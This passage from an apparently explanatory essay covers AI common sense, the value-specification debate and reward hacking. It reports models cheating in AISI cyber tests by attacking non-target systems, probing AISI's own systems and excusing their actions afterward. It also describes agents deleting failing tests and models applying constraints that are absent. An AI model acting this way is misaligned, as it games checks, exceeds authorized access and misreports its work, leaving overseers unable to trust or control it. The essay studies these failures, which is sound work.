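Here p_A is how often the model chooses the action that the constraint requires, such as driving, when the constraint applies. p_R is how often it chooses that same action after the edit removes the constraint. A model that always drives has S = 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always walks has S = 0 − 0 = 0. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the action that the constraint requires in 100 percent of trials when the constraint applied and in 18 percent when it didn't, so its selectivity is about 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82.

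| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest score of the ten models and was the only one to beat the human raters, though the raters' score was within the margins of error for three others, including Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest score, and some widely used models fell well short of the raters. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues had used the same ratings to choose the pairs.

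The models sometimes missed a constraint that applied, as with the car wash, and sometimes applied one that was absent, such as by driving to buy the gift card. All ten models made the second mistake more often. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed the constraint in more than half of its tries at a scenario, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the constrained action in both versions. It would have ranked first on a test that used only the version of each scenario with the constraint, but it ranked fourth when both versions were used.

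Caution alone doesn't seem to explain why a model applies an absent constraint. A needless drive of 50 meters does little harm, and a person unsure of the facts might reasonably choose it, but the scenarios state the relevant facts, and the human raters chose the constrained action only 10 percent of the time when the constraint was absent. A model that can't tell when a fact has stopped mattering still has Bar-Hillel's relevance problem, even if it knows the fact.

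The models missed constraints mostly in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. They chose correctly in these cases 73 percent of the time on average, compared with at least 92 percent for every other kind of constraint. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they chose driving only 46 percent of the time.

Telling the models to be more careful hardly helped. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on four models, including an instruction to list the conditions that the goal requires. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. When they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, because it applied constraints that were absent in about 43 percent of trials, up from 12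 percent.

### Having the knowledge and applying it

These models surely know that a car wash washes cars. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model has the relevant knowledge when it fails to use it. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, consists of impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, that include numbers inviting a calculation. They took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but done the calculation anyway, and asked the models about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. The models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

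This is good evidence that a model can have a fact and fail to act on it. The evidence is weaker for cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, because Wu and colleagues did not run the same check on them. They also selected SaliTrap's items because a model had failed on them, so its failure rates do not represent everyday use.

The models in both studies are older than those at the top of SimpleBench, but newer models still fail on some simple questions, especially about pictures. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a question about whether two more books would fit on a library shelf shown in a photograph. They would fit in the existing gaps, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had three tries apiece and got it wrong every time. The question is similar to the one about the trophy and the suitcase, but here the model has to judge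 the sizes from an image, so the failure could lie in perception rather than in commonsense knowledge about fitting.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models get easy questions right. It used 544 prompts in groups of four close variants and ran each prompt several times. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a group counted only if the model got every variant right on every run, those five averaged 85.8 percent of the groups. The best model scored 92.4 percent, and Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. These figures are only a rough guide to common sense, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had got wrong, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception,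 and only 16 of the prompts were about commonsense and physical reasoning.

Still, a model that applies its knowledge 98 percent of the time may be reliable enough for a single question but not for a long task. If a task requires 50 such judgments, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, the model will get all 50 right only about 36 percent of the time.

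## Whether common sense lets an AI system do what people mean

A model that got all 50 of those judgments right, and every later one too, might still not do what its user wants. More common sense would help the builder in McCarthy's story if he left the top off the bird cage because he didn't know that birds fly, but not if he knew and wanted to save on materials.

Value specification is conveying to an AI system what people want, including the conditions they leave unsaid. People use common sense to infer those conditions when someone asks them for something. Researchers who worry about powerful AI have argued for years over whether common sense would let a machine do the same.

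### A wish without common sense

In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a wheelchair user whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The user has an Outcome Pump, a device that makes a chosen outcome happen by any physically possible route. It doesn't take requests in English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and specifies that she should end up as far as possible from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The Pump also avoids any future in which its user presses a regret button, so as the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills the user.

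The user could forbid explosions, but then the mother might fall from a second-story window and break her neck. Each added rule prevents one disaster and leaves the others possible, much as McCarthy could always think of another condition the rowboat had to meet. Yudkowsky thinks the list is finite, since a finite brain makes all the judgments, but long. The user wants the mother alive, unburned and not traumatized, and would prefer that the family dog survive too.

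The worry behind the story has four premises:

1. An instruction names only a few of the things that matter to the person who gives it.
2. Between people, common sense supplies the rest. A human rescuer wouldn't even think of blowing up the building.
3. A system that pursues only what the instruction names gives everything else no weight, so it will sacrifice any amount of the rest for a small gain in what is named.
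4. The more options a system can find, the more likely it is that one of them involves such a sacrifice, and the less likely that anyone thought to forbid it.

Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general problem perverse instantiation, in which a system meets the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. Soares makes the same point about programs in *The Value Learning Problem*. They do what they are programmed to do, even when that doesn't match their programmers' intentions well.

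In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay is about how much it takes to describe what people value. He did not mean that an AI system would be unable to understand those values. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so the story does not show what would happen if it understood what people value.

### Loosemore's objection

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses a scenario in which a superintelligence programmed to maximize human happiness rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would not make such mistakes. We would question the sanity of a person who proposed rewiring people this way, so he found it odd to call a machine that did so superintelligent.

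Loosemore's main argument is that any real system would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities are unreliable, and it has to cut its searches short. It would therefore know that its reasoning sometimes leads to absurd conclusions. If its programmers told it that the jar plan was one of these and it went ahead anyway, it would be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they were not. He thought that no coherent system could contradict itself in this way.

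He traced the scenarios to the assumption that an AI system would be a logical reasoner maximizing a number attached to an explicit goal. Nobody had come close to making such a design work in general. Human minds do work, and he thought they do so by weighing many weak constraints at once. He expected a working AI system to do the same.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had answered an earlier version of the objection in 2013 with what became a slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care." He granted that a superintelligence would understand our wishes, perhaps better than we do, but argued that its goals would come from code people wrote before it was intelligent. Understanding what they had meant would give it no reason to replace those goals. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical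 value misspecification argument*, compares this to how people know that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction but don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

Bensinger's answer also addresses the argument from fallibility. The system learns from the programmers' protest that they did not want the jar plan, but this shows a mistake only if its goal is to do what they wanted. If its goal is a high happiness score, it can recheck its reasoning in response to the protest and still find that the jars score highest. Loosemore's contradiction arises only in a system that already pursues its programmers' intentions. Bensinger agreed that such a system would be safe to instruct, but thought that building one was the whole problem.

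Loosemore's point about design has held up better. A language model's answer depends on everything in the conversation and everything it learned in training, which is closer to the many weak constraints he had in mind. The model doesn't derive its plans from a single goal written in logic.

### What language models changed

Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, should make MIRI more optimistic. He divided the problem into building a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would, and building a system that pursues the outcomes the function rates highly. He thought GPT-4 was on its way to providing the function, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he intended, even when that differed from what he had literally said.

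Barnett thinks it matters that people can get these judgments by asking, since a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. He concedes that MIRI never expected AI systems to lack this understanding, and that GPT-4 had not completely solved value specification and might not care about human values at all. But he thinks MIRI had expected the function itself to be hard to get. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

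Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied in the comments on Barnett's post. Yudkowsky wrote that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting anything into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get in. He conceded that language models at the center of AI would be "a small update in favor of alignment success," since people might find a way to build a system's thinking out of human sentences. But he considered the success of deep learning a huge update in the other direction, because neural networks are opaque.

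Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. He denied that this solved a major part of the problem, and asked for concrete ways to use the ability. One participant suggested making AI systems think in text that people can read. Another comment compared consulting GPT-4 to dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, on the grounds that this is also easy to program and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. The reply was that a person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning throughout.

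Barnett has the better case on the narrower question. Anyone can now ask a machine whether blowing up the building is a good way to rescue someone, which nobody could do in 2007. But even if a model gives good advice, maximizing its approval may not be safe. Suppose a model approves one in every hundred bad plans. Someone who asks it about ten plans will seldom see a bad one approved, but a system that can generate 10,000 bad plans and look for approved ones will find about a hundred.

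Yudkowsky's distinction between predictions and preferences is also harder to apply to a language model than to a genie, because the same network holds the knowledge and chooses the actions. Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. One way to find out is to observe what models do when they can succeed at a task in a way its author would not want.

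### Three reasons to delete a test

Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to make the failing tests pass. Software tests are small programs that run a piece of code and check the result. There are ten, and three are failing. The agent can repair the code, so that ten out of ten pass, or delete the three failing tests, so that seven out of seven pass. Deleting them defeats the purpose, because the programmer wants working software and the tests only show where it is broken. An agent that deletes them may be failing in any of three ways:

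| Failure | What goes wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The agent doesn't know that deleting the tests defeats the purpose. | More knowledge |
| Oversight | It knows this but doesn't bring it to bear on the task. | Better reasoning, or a reminder |
| Disregard | It brings the fact to bear and deletes the tests anyway. | Training that changes what it pursues |

MYCIN gave bad advice on cholera because it lacked the relevant knowledge. The wrong answers about the car wash look like oversights, as do the SaliTrap cases in which models had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. Bensinger's genie understands what people mean but disregards it.

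Deleting the tests is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task while defeating its purpose. Developers can accidentally train agents to do this, because they often let an agent attempt many tasks and reinforce whatever led to high scores. If the score is the share of tests that pass, deleting the three failing tests earns 100 percent, just as repairing the code does, and takes much less work. The agent gets the same score whether or not it knew that people wanted the code repaired, so this training can teach even a model with excellent common sense to disregard what people mean.

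An agent that never deletes a test has not shown that it understands the purpose either, because the tests for a feature should be deleted when the programmer removes that feature. An evaluation could pair a case where the agent should delete tests with one where it should keep them, as CORE-100 pairs cases for everyday constraints.

### Evidence from models that cheat

AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, looked for this kind of behavior in its cybersecurity tests. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. They were allowed to hack, but AISI counted a shortcut as cheating if the rules forbade it or it lay outside the task's scope. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A second language model read the record of each attempt and flagged cheating. It may have missed some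 cases, so the rates are lower bounds.

All five models tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not the target. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. A model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

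These counts don't show why a model cheated, so AISI also read the reasoning that the models wrote while they worked. In some cases a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. These cases are the clearest evidence of disregard, provided that the written reasoning reflects what led to the action. Often the models wrote nothing about cheating, so they may not have noticed that they were cheating, or they may have disregarded it without writing that down.

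AISI then asked the models about what they had done. They did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but said it was allowed. AISI grants that the models may have misunderstood what was allowed, which would be ignorance, but they may also have been making excuses. One way to tell would be to describe the action to a fresh copy of the model, which has nothing to excuse, and ask whether the rules permit it. Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on SaliTrap.

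More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, so AISI inferred that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. OpenAI's results support this. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task will go beyond the target it is authorized to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The two models score almost the same on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, at 60.9 and 61.2. Astra is far ahead on some individual tests, but better general knowledge is unlikely to explain a drop from 48 percent to zero. OpenAI credits years of research on training models to stay within what people intend.

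The hacking test concerns a limit on what the model may attack. Another OpenAI test comes closer to the conditions that people leave unsaid. It measures how often models operating a computer produce a result the user would not want. The rate was 22.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.5 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Everyday rates are probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that tend to provoke misbehavior.

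Both tests measure what models did, not why. A model could produce an unwanted result on the computer tasks because it lacked the relevant knowledge, overlooked it or disregarded it. A model could score zero on the hacking test because it understands why the limit is there, or because it stops at every limit. To tell these two explanations for a zero apart, OpenAI would need a second version of the hacking test in which the user had authorized the other target.

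OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. This counts against the suggestion in the 2023 exchange that systems could think in text that people can read. It also makes disregard harder to study, because the best evidence that a model knew better is what it wrote before acting.

### When people disagree about what is obvious

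In the example of the failing tests, nearly every programmer would agree on what the user wants. Yudkowsky's first questions about the burning building are also easy to agree on, since nearly everyone would rather have their mother unhurt than badly burned. But he then asks whether it would be all right to save her if a convicted murderer died as a result, and whether a frozen head is a person. People give different answers to these questions, and common sense isn't enough to determine who is right.

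Tests of common sense tend to leave out requests that reasonable people would interpret differently. CORE-100 kept only scenarios on which its raters largely agreed, which makes sense for a test that needs correct answers. As a result, a high score doesn't show how a model handles such requests.

Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, make the disagreement part of the problem. Their example is whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when nobody has mentioned gifts. One guest may believe that people always bring gifts to birthday parties, and another that a host who wanted gifts would have said so. Both can reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Cotnareanu and colleagues therefore define the probability of a conclusion c, given the stated facts S, as an average over people:

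`AP(S, c) = E_R[ 1(S ∧ L(R) ⊢ c) ]`

Here R is a person chosen at random and L(R) is everything that person believes. The expression after E_R is 1 if c follows from the stated facts and those beliefs, and 0 if it doesn't. The average, E_R, is therefore the share of people who would reach the conclusion.

Since nobody can list everything a person believes, one method uses a language model to propose commonsense beliefs one at a time. After each one, a logic program checks whether the beliefs so far settle the question. The method repeats this many times and takes the majority answer. If 7 of 10 sets of beliefs support bringing a gift, the estimate is 0.7 and the answer is yes. The method was more accurate on several benchmarks than having a model reason step by step. But the beliefs come from a language model rather than a survey, so the 0.7 describes the model's output and may not match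 how people are divided.

Even an accurate estimate of what most people would do could mislead an agent that works for one person. If 70 percent of people would bring a gift, an agent that buys one for a user in the other 30 percent has followed common sense but not done what the user wanted. It would do better to ask. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context but asks when the answer could change the outcome, and it waits for a reply before consequential decisions. Judging which gaps are routine still takes common sense. Bar-Hillel's taxi example shows how easily an agent could misjudge this, since a traveler who asks for the cheapest way to the airport may or may not want to factor in the extra hour it takes.

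Asking helps less when the user has no settled view either. In the exchange with Barnett, Yudkowsky argued that a powerful system should have values such as keeping its impact low. He thought a model could not pick these up from human writing because they "aren't part of everyday human life". Another participant replied that people do write about these ideas. A model can learn the phrase "low impact" from such writing. Most people would roughly agree on what it means for a guest who borrows a kitchen, but they have had no occasion to agree on what it means for a system trying to cure cancer.
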